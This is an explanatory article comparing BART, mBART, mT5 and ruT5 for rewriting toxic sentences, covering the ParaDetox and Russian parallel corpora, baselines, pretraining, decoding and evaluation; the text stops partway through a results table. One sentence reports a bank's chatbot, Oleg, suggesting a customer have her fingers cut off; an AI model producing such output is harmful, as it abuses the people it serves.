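# BART, mBART, mT5 and ruT5 as rewriters of toxic text: results, errors and what the errors show

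## Rewriting toxic sentences and the paired data behind it

Text detoxification means rewriting an offensive sentence in neutral language while keeping its meaning. For example, "What exactly is your f*cking problem here?" becomes "What exactly is your problem here?" Researchers in natural language processing treat it as a kind of text style transfer, in which a program changes one attribute of a text, such as its formality or politeness, and leaves the rest alone.

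Most early systems learned from separate collections of toxic and clean text, because few sentences had been written both ways. In 2022 a group centred on the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology in Moscow published parallel corpora for English and Russian, in which toxic sentences are paired with neutral versions written by people. Such pairs make the task similar to translation, so encoder-decoder models can do it. These models read the whole input text, then write the output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The four compared here are BART for English, ruT5 for Russian, and the multilingual mBART and mT5. All four have already been trained on general text, so how they rewrite insults depends heavily on the pairs.

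### What a good rewrite has to do

*A Study on Manual and Automatic Evaluation for Text Style Transfer* (Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues, 2022) defines the task by three conditions. Given a toxic sentence x, the model must return a sentence y that is neutral in style, means the same as x, and is well formed. In this version of the definition, each condition is either met or not.

The second condition, that the rewrite means the same as the original, is nearly impossible to meet strictly, because removing an insult usually removes some of the meaning. Dementieva (2022), in *Methods for Fighting Harmful Multilingual Textual Content*, a doctoral thesis from the same group, therefore replaces it with a similarity score that must meet a task-dependent threshold. Fluency also has a threshold, because people make typos online and a detoxifier doesn't need to produce perfect prose. *MultiParaDetox*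 (2024), which extends the data collection to more languages, only requires the output to be as fluent as the input.

The conditions conflict. A program that returns the sentence unchanged keeps all its meaning and fluency but fails completely on style. One that outputs "Have a nice day" for every insult meets the style condition but loses the meaning.

Dementieva describes two uses for detoxification. The Russian social network VK already prompts users to replace rude words with stickers, and a detoxifier could go further by suggesting a civil version of the whole message before it is sent, leaving the choice to the writer. A detoxifier could also rewrite chatbot messages before users see them. Tinkoff Bank's assistant, Oleg, once suggested that a customer should have her fingers cut off, though rewriting would not have helped there because the content itself was the problem and no polite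 paraphrase would have been worth sending. The group's project page, *Text Detoxification with Parallel Data*, adds a third use, which is cleaning text scraped for training a language model so that developers can keep toxic samples in rewritten form rather than discard them.

This work does not rely on a theory of toxicity. Dementieva counts a message as toxic if annotators considered it toxic, and gives no further definition. The organisers of the Russian competition described below used the working definition "insults or obscene and rude words", as quoted in *Russian Texts Detoxification with Levenshtein Editing* (2022), a paper on one of the entries. They instructed human raters to count any swear word or open aggression as toxic, but not sarcasm, covert aggression or extreme informality. The organisers of a later contest, PAN's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2025* (2025),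 tried to pick sentences whose toxicity was explicit and removable. The field therefore works mostly on rude wording and largely leaves out contempt expressed in polite language.

### How ParaDetox came about

The English corpus, *ParaDetox* (Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues, 2022), began with 21,000 sentences, 7,000 each from Jigsaw (a public set of comments labelled for toxicity), Reddit and Twitter. Each sentence had 5 to 20 tokens, and an automatic classifier had marked it as toxic with a confidence above 0.8. Paid workers on the crowdsourcing platform Yandex.Toloka then worked on the sentences in three separate tasks.

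1. Three workers see each toxic sentence and rewrite it so that it no longer sounds offensive and still means the same. A worker who finds this impossible can press "I can't rewrite the text" and give a reason.
2. Other workers see the original beside the rewrite and judge whether the two mean the same.
3. Others again see only the rewrite and judge whether it contains an offence or a swear word.

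The group explained the job mostly by example. "An unsuitable president" is a good rewrite of "A president who is an *diot". "You are a great guy" is a bad rewrite of "You are an **iot" because it turns a negative sentence into a positive one, and a neutral rewrite may stay negative. Under the instructions for the second task, "Parliament is unsuitable" counts as a match for a much cruder remark about parliament, but a rewrite that drops a clause about the wind on somebody's holiday does not match the original.

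Free text can't be checked automatically, so the group paid for a rewrite only after it had passed both later tasks, and for an "I can't rewrite" only if at least one other worker agreed. Workers earned two cents per page of five sentences. They had to pass a training round and an exam before judging anything, and the group banned people who pasted the input back or typed non-words. Three to five workers judged each item in the second and third tasks. The group combined their votes with Dawid-Skene aggregation, a statistical method that gives more weight to workers who tend to agree with the others, and kept only labels with a confidence above 90%.

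None of the tasks checks whether the rewrite is fluent. Dementieva relies on the meaning check to catch garbled text, reasoning that a senseless sentence cannot mean the same as a sensible one. That check probably removes gibberish, but it lets typos and clumsy grammar through, and the corpus has some ("You're taking credit fro something i wanted to do").

The process produced 20,437 rewrites of 12,610 toxic sentences and cost $811.55. About 40% of the input sentences yielded nothing usable. Jigsaw was the hardest source: 3,054 of its 7,000 sentences yielded usable rewrites, compared with 4,947 for Reddit and 4,609 for Twitter. The group also searched ParaNMT, a large existing corpus of machine-made paraphrases, for pairs with one toxic and one neutral sentence. Workers approved 1,393 of the 6,000 candidates.

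The different sizes reported for ParaDetox, sometimes within a single paper, can mostly be reconciled. The training part has 11,939 items and the test part 671, which add up to 12,610, the total number of toxic sentences. Both figures must therefore count toxic sentences, although Logacheva and colleagues call them sentence pairs. Their text gives an average of 1.66 rewrites per sentence and their table gives 1.62; dividing the number of rewrites by the number of sentences supports the table's figure. They checked the test part by hand to remove sentences that no one could detoxify and rewrites that were still toxic, but did not check the training part this way.

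Dementieva had three language researchers check 200 random pairs from the English and Russian corpora, and they found at most 10% invalid. That is a good result for work that paid two cents, though a model trained on the data may still learn from more than a thousand bad examples.

*LLM in the Loop* (2025) keeps the three-task design but uses GPT-4o-mini instead of crowd workers for all three tasks, producing 8,276 pairs for hate speech.

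### The Russian corpus

The group used the same procedure to collect the Russian pairs for RUSSE-2022, a competition its laboratory ran with the companies MTS and SberDevices (SkoltechNLP, *Russian Text Detoxification*). According to the organisers' account, *RUSSE-2022* (2022), it was the first detoxification contest to offer parallel training data and the first to have people judge the outputs.

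Adapting the collection process to Russian required a new toxicity classifier, a translated interface, new exam questions and workers from Russian-speaking regions. The input was 20,000 sentences from comments on Odnoklassniki and Pikabu and 10,000 from Russian Twitter. Dementieva reports that 8,500 of these 30,000 sentences received at least one accepted rewrite, with 15,560 rewrites in all. This 28% yield was less than half the English one. Dementieva says this is because many of the Russian sentences were strings of rude phrases with no particular content for workers to preserve.

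Some pairs passed the meaning check even though the rewrite changed or lost part of the original meaning. One worker turned "these b*stards should be shot for cruelty to animals" into "these people should be punished for cruelty to animals". The rewrite removes the insult but also replaces a call for shooting with a call for punishment. *Exploring Cross-lingual Textual Style Transfer with Large Multilingual Language Models* (2022) reproduces a pair in which "You won't believe how many f*cked up people are on the planet" becomes "You won't believe how many people like that are there on the planet". With the insult removed, "like that" has nothing to refer to.

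The reported sizes of this corpus are harder to reconcile than the English ones. Logacheva and colleagues' evaluation study divides it into 6,947 sentences for training, 800 for validation and 875 for testing. That makes 8,622, slightly more than Dementieva's 8,500. MERA's *ruDetox*, a test in a Russian benchmark for language models, reuses the data with 6,948 and 800 items. Other experiments use 5,058, 1,000 and 1,000, or 7,058 altogether, which cannot be a different split of the full 8,622. Two Russian scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same test set. The 875-sentence set comes from the competition, and *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) still uses it.

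### What a model can learn from the pairs

Workers got no instructions about how much to change, and they changed little. English rewrites differ from their originals by 1.36 edits on average, where an edit is the deletion, insertion or replacement of one or more adjacent words. Average length falls from 12.1 to 10.4 words. Logacheva and colleagues also counted how many edits involved the most common swear words, using a short hand-made list (f*ck, sh*t, a*s, b*tch, d*mn and their variants).

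| Share of all edits | Jigsaw | Reddit | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common swear word deleted | 2.3% | 19% | 15% |
| Common swear word replaced | 0.6% | 9.1% | 7.1% |
| Other words deleted | 30% | 26% | 23% |
| Other words replaced | 60% | 41% | 47% |
| Other words inserted | 6.8% | 5.7% | 8.2% |

Common swear words thus account for about 3% of the edits in Jigsaw, 28% in Reddit and 22% in Twitter. (The paper's running text has 22% for Reddit and 30% for Twitter, apparently with the two sources swapped.)

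The Jigsaw figure doesn't mean that the Jigsaw sentences were mild, because "moron", "idiot" and "stupid" are not on the list. When a worker changes "why would anyone believe this moron?" to "why would anyone believe this person?", the edit is counted under other words. Jigsaw's insults are more often of this sort, ordinary dictionary words that hurt because of whom they describe, which would also help to explain why so few of its sentences survived.

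By Logacheva and colleagues' counts, replacements outnumber deletions in every source, even Reddit, where they make up 50% against 45%. Many edits were still deletions, and Logacheva and colleagues take the drop in length as a sign of this. Some of the replacements have nothing to do with toxicity. Workers fixed capital letters and punctuation, changed "dont" to "don't", and turned colloquial phrases into standard ones. A model trained on the pairs will learn to make these changes along with the detoxification, since nothing in the data separates the two.

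The paired data also contains a lot of copying. When a person changes one spot in a twelve-word sentence, most of the correct output repeats the input. This is mostly desirable, but a model can very easily learn to leave the whole sentence unchanged.

Some workers also overcorrected, replacing neutral words such as "dead", "murder" and "penis" with euphemisms, apparently because they thought any sensitive subject was improper. The toxicity check could not catch these changes because the euphemisms were inoffensive, and the meaning check would also pass them if they were close enough to the original words. As a result, some pairs in the corpus train models to replace neutral words.

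### Sentences that nobody could rewrite

The sentences that workers gave up on never became pairs. Logacheva and colleagues sort examples of them under the three reasons that workers gave.

- **Unclear content.** "Some stinks cannot be unstunk." The worker can't tell what the sentence means, so there is nothing to carry over.
- **Toxic content.** "They simply are too stupid to do otherwise." The insult is the message, and a rewrite without it would be a different message.
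- **No toxicity.** "This idea seems to be a rather ignorant one." The worker sees nothing to remove.

The last group casts doubt on the classifier, which had labelled every one of these sentences toxic with a confidence above 0.8. The sorting is also rough. A comment that calls anyone backing the Republican ticket "a complete idiot" is filed under unclear content, though its meaning is clear. Yet the corpus includes "some idiots no longer believe in national sovereignty", rewritten with "people" in place of "idiots".

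Leaving such sentences out was sensible, because workers who had to rewrite everything would have produced a lot of bad rewrites. But it means that every training example includes a rewrite, so the data used to fine-tune a model (train it further on this one task) contains no examples where the right response is to decline. The fine-tuned model will write something even when the input is "they simply are too stupid to do otherwise". The group has released the rejected sentences separately, and suggests on its project page that others could use them to train a classifier to predict whether a sentence can be detoxified.

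### Three baselines

Scores for the four models mean little without something simple to hold them against, and three baselines recur in this literature.

The Duplicate baseline returns the input unchanged, so it gives the lower bound for style transfer and the upper bound for meaning preservation. Any measure that ranks it highly is flawed.

Delete removes every word that appears on a list of toxic words. This works well when the swear word is padding, as in "because its f*cking reposted so much", but it leaves a fragment when the sentence needs the toxic word to be complete. For example, "Your types of examples are idiotic" becomes "your types of examples are." Delete also misses toxic words that aren't on the list, so "to suggest otherwise is stupidly inflammatory" passes through unchanged.

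The most elaborate of the three, condBERT, needs no pairs either. It builds on BERT, a network trained to guess hidden words from their context. As Dementieva describes it, the developers first train a simple classifier to tell toxic sentences from neutral ones by their words, and use the weight that each word receives as its toxicity score. Within a sentence, a word counts as toxic if its score s exceeds the threshold

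t = max(0.2, max(s₁, …, sₙ) / 2),

that is, if it scores above 0.2 and above half the score of the worst word present. The threshold adapts so that the method marks neither half the sentence nor nothing at all. BERT then proposes replacements, which may run to several tokens. The method penalises toxic candidates and ranks the rest by how close they are in meaning to the original word.

The weakness of condBERT is that it has to replace a toxic word with something, and fluent, neutral words that fit the context may not keep the writer's meaning. For example, it turns "your types of examples are idiotic" into "your types of examples are very interesting", which is neutral and grammatical but reverses what the writer meant.

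*Methods for Detoxification of Texts for the Russian Language* (2021), which predates the large parallel corpora, tested condBERT on Russian and found that no single method was best on every measure. Some texts only need the obscene word deleted, others need a milder synonym, and some need a new sentence. The Delete method can handle the first kind, and condBERT can sometimes handle the second. Neither can handle the third, because both keep the original sentence structure and edit only single words.

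## How the four models are pretrained and fine-tuned

Unlike Delete and condBERT, an encoder-decoder model rewrites the whole sentence. It can therefore change the structure, but it also has to reproduce every word worth keeping, so its tendency to copy its input matters a lot. That tendency depends on pretraining, in which developers train the network on a huge amount of ordinary text, and on fine-tuning with the pairs of toxic and neutral sentences.

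### How an encoder-decoder model writes

All four models are Transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017 for translation. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) explains the design. The program splits the input into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. The encoder passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called self-attention updates every list with a weighted average of the others. The weights depend on the words involved, so "dog" in "walk the dog" gets different numbers from "dog" in "you filthy dog".

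The decoder writes the output from left to right. At each step it uses the tokens written so far and the encoder's numbers for the whole input to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A decoding rule then picks one token, and the process repeats until it picks the token that marks the end. Because the decoder has access to the entire input when it writes the first word, an insult at the end of a sentence can affect how the rewrite begins.

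This design lets the decoder generate any word. It can therefore repeat the insult where it stood in the original text, and only training can make that unlikely.

### BART and mBART rebuild the whole text

Pretraining needs no human labels, because the developers damage ordinary text and train the network to restore it. This section compares the methods on one sentence: "The mayor told us this person would fix the bridge by Friday."

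Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *BART*, hid 30% of the tokens in each document. They cut them out in runs of random length, three tokens on average, and put a single blank in place of each run. They also shuffled the sentences of the document, which changes nothing when there is only one. With two runs of two words removed, the exercise looks like this:

- Input: "The mayor ___ this person would fix the ___ Friday."
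- Output: "The mayor told us this person would fix the bridge by Friday."

A blank can stand for any number of tokens, including none, so the network also has to predict how many are missing. It outputs the full original text, and it can copy eight of the 12 words from the input.

Lewis and colleagues compared several ways of damaging the training text, and networks trained with such blanks did well on nearly every test. The exception was writing long answers to open questions, and the researchers suggest that BART is less effective when the input only loosely constrains the output. In summarisation, by contrast, they describe the information as "copied from the input but manipulated", which is close to what BART does in pretraining. Detoxification fits that description even better, so on this reasoning BART should suit it well.

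Liu, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Multilingual Denoising Pre-training for Neural Machine Translation*, applied the same method to 25 languages and called the result mBART. They hid 35% of the words, in slightly longer runs than BART's. English and Russian supplied the most text by far, at 301 and 278 gigabytes. The main addition is a language token, a special symbol that names a language. The decoder starts from this token, so a user can set the output language by choosing it. For the example sentence, the input and output would be the same as for BART, with an English token added to each.

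Tang, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Multilingual Translation with Extensible Multilingual Pretraining and Finetuning*, extended mBART from 25 languages to 50. They added 25 language tokens and continued the pretraining for 300,000 steps on text in all 50 languages. They could keep the vocabulary because the mBART team had built it from text in 100 languages. Translation quality in the original 25 languages hardly changed. The detoxification studies discussed below use this larger version, mBART-50.

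### T5, mT5 and ruT5 write only what is missing

T5 is an English model from Google and the parent of both mT5 and ruT5. In their basic method, Raffel and colleagues hide 15% of the tokens, and give each gap its own numbered marker instead of an identical blank. The network writes only the missing pieces, each after the marker of its gap. With the markers shown here as (A), (B) and (C), and two single words removed, the example becomes:

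- Input: "The mayor (A) us this person would fix the (B) by Friday."
- Output: "(A) told (B) bridge (C)"

The last marker ends the list. Neither of the two words in the output appears in the input, so the model copies no text in this exercise. Raffel and colleagues chose it mainly because training on short outputs takes less computation than training on whole texts.

In *mT5*, Xue, Constant and colleagues (2020) kept this method, with gaps of three tokens on average, and applied it to web text in 101 languages. mT5 has no language token, so the output language depends on the input alone, and the output sometimes switches to the wrong language. In *A Family of Pretrained Transformer Language Models for Russian*, Zmitrovich, Abramov and colleagues (2023) used the T5 method to pretrain ruT5 on 300 gigabytes of Russian text from Wikipedia, news sites, books and the web.

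| Model | Languages | Parameters | Vocabulary | Output in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | English | About 10% more than a BERT of the same size | Same tokens as GPT-2 | Whole text |
| mBART | 25, later 50 | About 680 million | 250,000 tokens | Whole text |
| mT5 | 101 | 300 million (Small), 580 million (Base), 1.2 billion (Large), up to 13 billion | 250,000 tokens | Missing pieces |
| ruT5 | Russian | 222 million (base), 737 million (large) | 32,000 tokens | Missing pieces |

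Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a network, and their count is a poor guide to how these models compare. The basic T5 model has about 220 million, so mT5-Base is more than twice as big, but Xue and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger vocabulary. Most of the extra parameters therefore represent tokens for other languages and don't help with an English or Russian sentence. Zmitrovich and colleagues found that ruT5-base averaged 62.3 on a set of Russian language-understanding tests, while mT5-Large averaged 56.0 with more than five times as many parameters.

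The pretraining texts also differ in how much obscene language they contain, which could matter for detoxification. Raffel and colleagues discarded every web page that contained even one word from a public list of obscene words, and Xue and colleagues did the same for mT5. mT5's pretraining text therefore contains few swear words. This might make the model less likely to write one, or worse at recognising one in the input, but neither paper tests this.

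### What fine-tuning rewards

For fine-tuning, researchers feed the toxic sentence to the encoder and train the decoder to produce the human rewrite. If x is the toxic sentence and y₁, …, y_T are the tokens of the rewrite, the training procedure lowers the loss

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where t runs from 1 to T. For each token of the rewrite, the formula takes the probability that the model gave to that token, given the input and the correct earlier tokens, and turns it into a penalty. A probability of 1 costs nothing and a probability near 0 costs a lot. The decoder receives the correct earlier tokens even where it would have written something else, a practice known as teacher forcing. Pretraining uses the same formula, with the damaged text as x.

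The formula treats all tokens alike, whether or not they carry the insult. Suppose the toxic sentence is "The mayor told us this idiot would fix the bridge by Friday" and the human rewrite replaces "idiot" with "person". If each word is one token, 11 of the 12 target tokens repeat the input. Three imaginary models assign different probabilities to these target tokens. The first gives every token in a 32,000-token vocabulary the same probability. The second, a near-copier, gives each repeated word a probability of 0.99 but gives "person" only 0.001, because it puts most of the probability on "idiot". The third also gives each repeated word 0.99, but gives "person" 0.5.

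| Model | Loss on the 11 repeated words | Loss on "person" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even guessing | 114.1 | 10.4 | 124.5 |
| Near-copier | 0.1 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Has learned the edit | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The model that copies its input almost unchanged has removed 94% of the loss without learning anything about toxicity, so a low average loss does not show that a model can detoxify text.

About 98% of the near-copier's remaining loss comes from the single word it gets wrong, so further training acts almost entirely on the edit. This would explain why Logacheva and colleagues found that 1,000 training examples were enough for BART to produce mostly non-toxic output by their automatic measure.

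Real pairs are less tidy than this one. People made 1.36 edits per English sentence on average, and in Russian one edit can force another. The page for s-nlp's *ruT5-base-detox*, a released version of ruT5 fine-tuned on the Russian competition data, shows the model rewriting "Это полная х**ня!" ("This is complete bullsh*t!") as "Это полный бред!" ("This is complete nonsense!"). The new noun is masculine and the old one feminine, so the adjective's ending also has to change, and only "Это" stays the same.

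Before it is fine-tuned on any toxic pairs, BART copies its input almost unchanged. Logacheva and colleagues ran this untuned model on their English test set and compared it with Duplicate, the baseline that returns the input. Their automatic measures run from 0 to 1 and cover style transfer accuracy (STA, the share of outputs that a classifier labels non-toxic), content similarity (SIM), fluency (FL) and a joint score (J).

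| | STA | SIM | FL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART without fine-tuning | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Duplicate | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.02 |

Before fine-tuning, BART returns a toxic sentence practically unchanged. This would be expected from its pretraining, which taught it to restore damaged text, because a sentence containing an insult is still intact. BART therefore starts fine-tuning with two of the three conditions for a good rewrite already met and only has to learn to remove toxicity. Before fine-tuning, mT5 and ruT5 should behave quite differently, because their pretraining never required them to produce a complete sentence. During fine-tuning, they have to learn both to write out the whole text and to change the right part of it.

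### Choosing the words: greedy decoding and beam search

A trained model outputs probabilities for the next token, and a separate decoding rule uses them to build a sentence. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, takes the most probable token at each step. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial sentences, called the beam size. At each step it extends them with every possible next token, multiplies the token probabilities in each result, and keeps the most probable ones. Liu, Gu and colleagues used a beam size of 5 for mBART's translations, while Raffel and colleagues used greedy decoding in their basic set-up.

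Suppose that after "The mayor told us" a model gives "this" a probability of 0.6 and "he" 0.4. After "this", the probabilities are 0.4 for "person", 0.35 for "man" and 0.25 for "idiot". After "he", the probability of "would" is 0.95. Greedy decoding picks "this" and then "person", with a combined probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Beam search with a beam size of 2 also keeps "he" after the first step, so it finds the more probable "he would", at 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38.

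Greedy decoding and beam search can both keep an insult even after fine-tuning has made a neutral word more likely than not, because the model may divide that probability among several neutral words. An insult can have many acceptable replacements, and the training data often includes more than one for the same sentence. Suppose a model gives "idiot" 0.30, "person" 0.25, "man" 0.20, "guy" 0.15 and other neutral words 0.10 between them. It puts 70% of its probability on neutral words, yet greedy decoding writes "idiot". If the rest of the sentence is equally probable after each option, beam search also chooses "idiot". This example is hypothetical and doesn't measure how often real models fail this way.

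### Does rebuilding whole texts lead to copying?

BART and mBART might leave more insults in place than mT5 and ruT5 because of differences in their pretraining tasks. This is a hypothesis for detoxification, and the best evidence for any part of it comes from translation.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Copying Behaviors of Pre-Training for Neural Machine Translation*, trained two systems to translate English into German on 4.5 million sentence pairs. One started from mBART and the other from random weights. They measured the share of output words that were copied from the source sentence. Names and numbers should be copied, and in the human translations the share was 8.5%.

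After 100 training steps, the mBART system copied 89% of its words, while the system without pretraining copied none. Further training removed most of the excess copying. The finished mBART system copied 10.8% of its words, compared with 9.3% for the other system, and 27.6% of its copies were wrong, compared with 17.4%. Its translations were still better overall. *On the Shortcut Learning in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2024) gives the same explanation for excess copying and adds that such pretraining can also cause output in the wrong language.

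Pretraining like mBART's causes copying, at least in translation. It is hard to say whether the effect is stronger or weaker in detoxification. A translation system has to replace most words of its input, so millions of training examples discourage copying. In detoxification nearly every copied word is correct, and training discourages copying only at the insult, which could leave much more of the original tendency in place. But that tendency also does much less harm in detoxification, because most of the output should be a copy of the input.

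That experiment also lacks a comparison with T5's method, because the other system had no pretraining. Raffel and colleagues made that comparison for other purposes. They trained otherwise similar networks either to rebuild whole texts or to write only the missing pieces, and the results after fine-tuning were close. On English-German translation, the two whole-text versions scored 26.78 and 26.79 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a human translation, and the missing-pieces version with numbered markers scored 26.98. Summarisation scores differed even less. These results are evidence against a large lasting effect of the pretraining task. But BLEU doesn't single out copied words, and these networks had 262,144 steps of fine-tuning, far more than anyone reports for mBART on toxic text. A difference that disappeared over that many steps could remain after fewer.

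*Exploring Cross-lingual Textual Style Transfer with Large Multilingual Language Models* is the one direct report of mBART copying its input in detoxification. The researchers added small extra layers to mBART, trained them on 5 million news sentences in each language, and then trained the connections between encoder and decoder on pairs of toxic and neutral text. The resulting models tended to return the input unchanged. The researchers thought better settings might help, and they didn't test a T5-type model for comparison, so the experiment can't establish whether the pretraining task caused the copying.

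Beam search can make copying worse in translation. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reports that copies of the source rose from 2.6% of outputs with a beam size of 1 to 3.5% with a beam size of 20. According to that study, a copy usually starts with an improbable word, which only a wide beam keeps, but becomes very probable once it has started. *Understanding and Improving Sequence-to-Sequence Pretraining for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) found that larger beams produced more copied words when the decoder was also pretrained, with a figure of 19.4 against 13.9 and 12.9 for the other versions tested.

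Grammar correction is a closer parallel to detoxification because most of its output also repeats the input. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (2022) found that grammar correction did not suffer from the wide-beam problem. Beam size therefore probably matters little for detoxification compared with the probabilities that the model assigns to the insult and its replacements.

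Liu, Wang and colleagues also tried adjusting those probabilities during decoding. They multiplied the score of every word that occurs in the source by 0.7, which reduced the share of wrong copies from 27.6% to 16.8%. In the split-vote example above, this would lower "idiot" from 0.30 to 0.21, so "person" would win with 0.25. A word like "bridge", at 0.99, would still win by a wide margin. The method therefore looks well suited to detoxification, but they tested it only on translation.

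### Training recipes and checkpoints

Logacheva and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of BART with a learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, of 0.00003. They report training for 10,000 epochs, or full passes through the data, but almost certainly mean 10,000 steps. With 11,939 toxic sentences and eight sentences per step, 10,000 epochs would take nearly 15 million steps, about 30 times as many as Lewis and colleagues used to pretrain BART.

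*Exploring Cross-lingual Textual Style Transfer with Large Multilingual Language Models* reports training mT5 for 40,000 steps and mBART for 1,000, 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000, with eight sentences per step. The combined English and Russian training set had 10,000 pairs, so mT5 went through it 32 times and mBART between 0.8 and 8 times, depending on the number of steps.

The researchers say mT5 needs more fine-tuning because its pretraining used only unlabelled text, whereas the original T5 was also trained on labelled tasks. Xue and colleagues confirm that mT5's pretraining used only unlabelled text. But this explains why mT5 should need longer fine-tuning than T5, not why it should need longer than mBART. The pretraining tasks suggest another reason, which is that mBART can already write out a full sentence before fine-tuning and mT5 can't. The researchers didn't test either explanation by training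 mBART and mT5 for the same number of steps.

The models also did not all start at the same stage of training. Developers publish models as checkpoints, which are saved copies of all the parameters at some point in training. The study links to an mBART checkpoint that Tang and colleagues had already fine-tuned to translate between many languages. That fine-tuning trained the model to replace nearly every word of the input, whereas denoising trains a model to keep most of them. Any copying by this model is therefore weaker evidence about denoising than copying by an mBART without that fine-tuning would be.

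Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2023) describe their mBART-50 in *Exploring Methods for Cross-lingual Text Style Transfer* as pretrained only on denoising. For some experiments they trained it further on paraphrases and translations before fine-tuning it on the toxic pairs, and they set its language tokens explicitly for input and output. So "mBART" refers to different models in the two studies, and a gap between their scores may come from the checkpoint as much as from the fine-tuning.

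Even mT5's size is uncertain. The 2022 study names the small and base versions in its text and results, but its links lead to base and large. If the links are right, the model in the "small" rows has 1.2 billion parameters, four times as many as the name implies. The text is more likely to be right, because the "small" model mostly does worse than the "base" one. Dementieva and colleagues also state that all their multilingual models have fewer than a billion parameters even in the large versions, which isn't true of mT5-Large.

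## How rewrites are scored and where the scores fail

A comparison between two models depends on how their rewrites are scored. Most researchers use automatic scores from other neural networks because human rating is slow and expensive. The Russian competition RUSSE-2022 scored the same rewrites both ways, and the system with the best automatic score came last with human judges.

### Three networks and a formula

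Style transfer accuracy (STA) comes from a toxicity classifier. For English, *Exploring Cross-lingual Textual Style Transfer with Large Multilingual Language Models* uses a RoBERTa classifier trained on Jigsaw comments. A sentence counts as toxic only if the classifier's confidence is above 0.8, so a rewrite at 0.7 passes. The classifier is better at ranking sentences by toxicity than at labeling them toxic or neutral, and STA depends on the labels. Given one toxic and one neutral sentence, it scores the toxic one higher about 98% of the time (an AUC-ROC of 0.98). But its F1-score, which reflects both missed toxic sentences and false alarms, is only 0.76 out of a maximum of 1.

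For the Russian competition, Logacheva and colleagues scored rewrites with the same classifier that had picked the toxic sentences for the corpus. Kinds of abuse that this classifier misses are therefore rare in the test set, and a model that writes them is not penalized.

Content similarity (SIM) comes from sentence embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes for a sentence, after training that gives sentences with similar meanings similar lists. If u is the embedding of the toxic input and v that of the rewrite, SIM is the cosine of the angle between them:

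SIM = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

Cosine similarity between two embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the texts, is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. The Russian embeddings come from LaBSE, a multilingual network, and the English ones from a network trained on paraphrases. In both languages, the score compares the model's output with the toxic input, not with a human-written rewrite. Logacheva and colleagues chose this because most style transfer projects have no human rewrites.

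A classifier of acceptability scores fluency (FL). The English one was trained on CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as acceptable or unacceptable. Russian had no such collection, so the group trained a classifier to tell real sentences from ones they had corrupted by randomly replacing, deleting and shuffling words. Its training data contains a lot of scrambled text but few of the mistakes that a fluent model might make. In *Exploring Cross-lingual Textual Style Transfer with Large Multilingual Language Models*, the Russian score also accounts for the quality of the source, so a rewrite is penalized only for being worse than the original.

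The joint score multiplies the three values for each sentence and then averages over all n sentences:

J = (1/n) Σᵢ STA(yᵢ) · SIM(xᵢ, yᵢ) · FL(yᵢ),

where xᵢ is a toxic sentence and yᵢ its rewrite. Here are three possible rewrites of "The mayor told us this idiot would fix the bridge by Friday", with invented scores.

| Output | STA | SIM | FL | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The mayor told us this idiot would fix the bridge by Friday." | 0 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0 |
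| "Everyone deserves respect." | 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| "The mayor told us this person would fix the bridge by Friday." | 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

The copy fails on STA, and the platitude fails on SIM. The good rewrite passes on every metric, though its SIM score drops slightly because it removes the insult, as the task required.

J multiplies the three scores for each sentence before averaging the results. A system that produced one output of each kind would average 0.67 on STA, 0.67 on SIM and 0.97 on FL. Multiplying those averages gives 0.43, but J is only 0.32. A system that alternates between copies and platitudes can have respectable averages on every measure without writing a usable sentence, but its J will be low.

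### What the human raters had to judge

For the competition, Logacheva and colleagues ran separate rating projects for toxicity, content and fluency, with 10 to 12 native Russian speakers judging each sentence. Every judgement ends up as 0 or 1, so the human J is the share of rewrites that pass on all three.

Covert aggression and sarcasm count as non-toxic, so a model could change "this idiot" to "this genius" and the result would be rated non-toxic even if the sarcasm was obvious. Counts of surviving insults based on these ratings therefore include only open insults.

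The content guideline is generally strict. "I want to eat" doesn't match "I want to eat and sleep", and a senseless output never matches. But raters had to accept changes that detoxification makes inevitable, and the guideline's example is replacing "idiot" with "person" or "individual". That rewrite gets full marks for content even though it removes the writer's low opinion of the person. A stricter rule would produce far more meaning errors from the same rewrites. Raters also score content separately from toxicity, so a perfect copy of an insult scores 1 for content.

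Raters scored the fluency of both the source and the rewrite on a three-point scale, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. A rewrite passed if it was at least as fluent as its source.

Raters had to score above 80% in an exam, and they were banned if they fell below 70% on control questions or finished a page in under 15 seconds. About 10% of the final labels were still wrong when each sentence had three ratings. With ten ratings, the error rate was at most 3% for toxicity and content and 6% for fluency.

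The raters often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.522 for toxicity, 0.448 for content and 0.394 for fluency. Experts agreed only slightly more, with 0.584, 0.458 and 0.463, so careless workers are not the main cause. It is hard to judge whether a rewrite "means the same", and careful people reach different answers.

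### Two rankings of the same rewrites

The competition had ten teams and four baselines, and the organisers added the human-written rewrites as a fifteenth entry. SkoltechNLP gave the teams two weeks with the test sentences, and each team chose one model for people to rate. The table orders the entries by human J, with each entry's place in brackets.

| Entry | Automatic STA | SIM | FL | J | Human STA | SIM | FL | J |
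|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.49 (11) | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.65 (1) |
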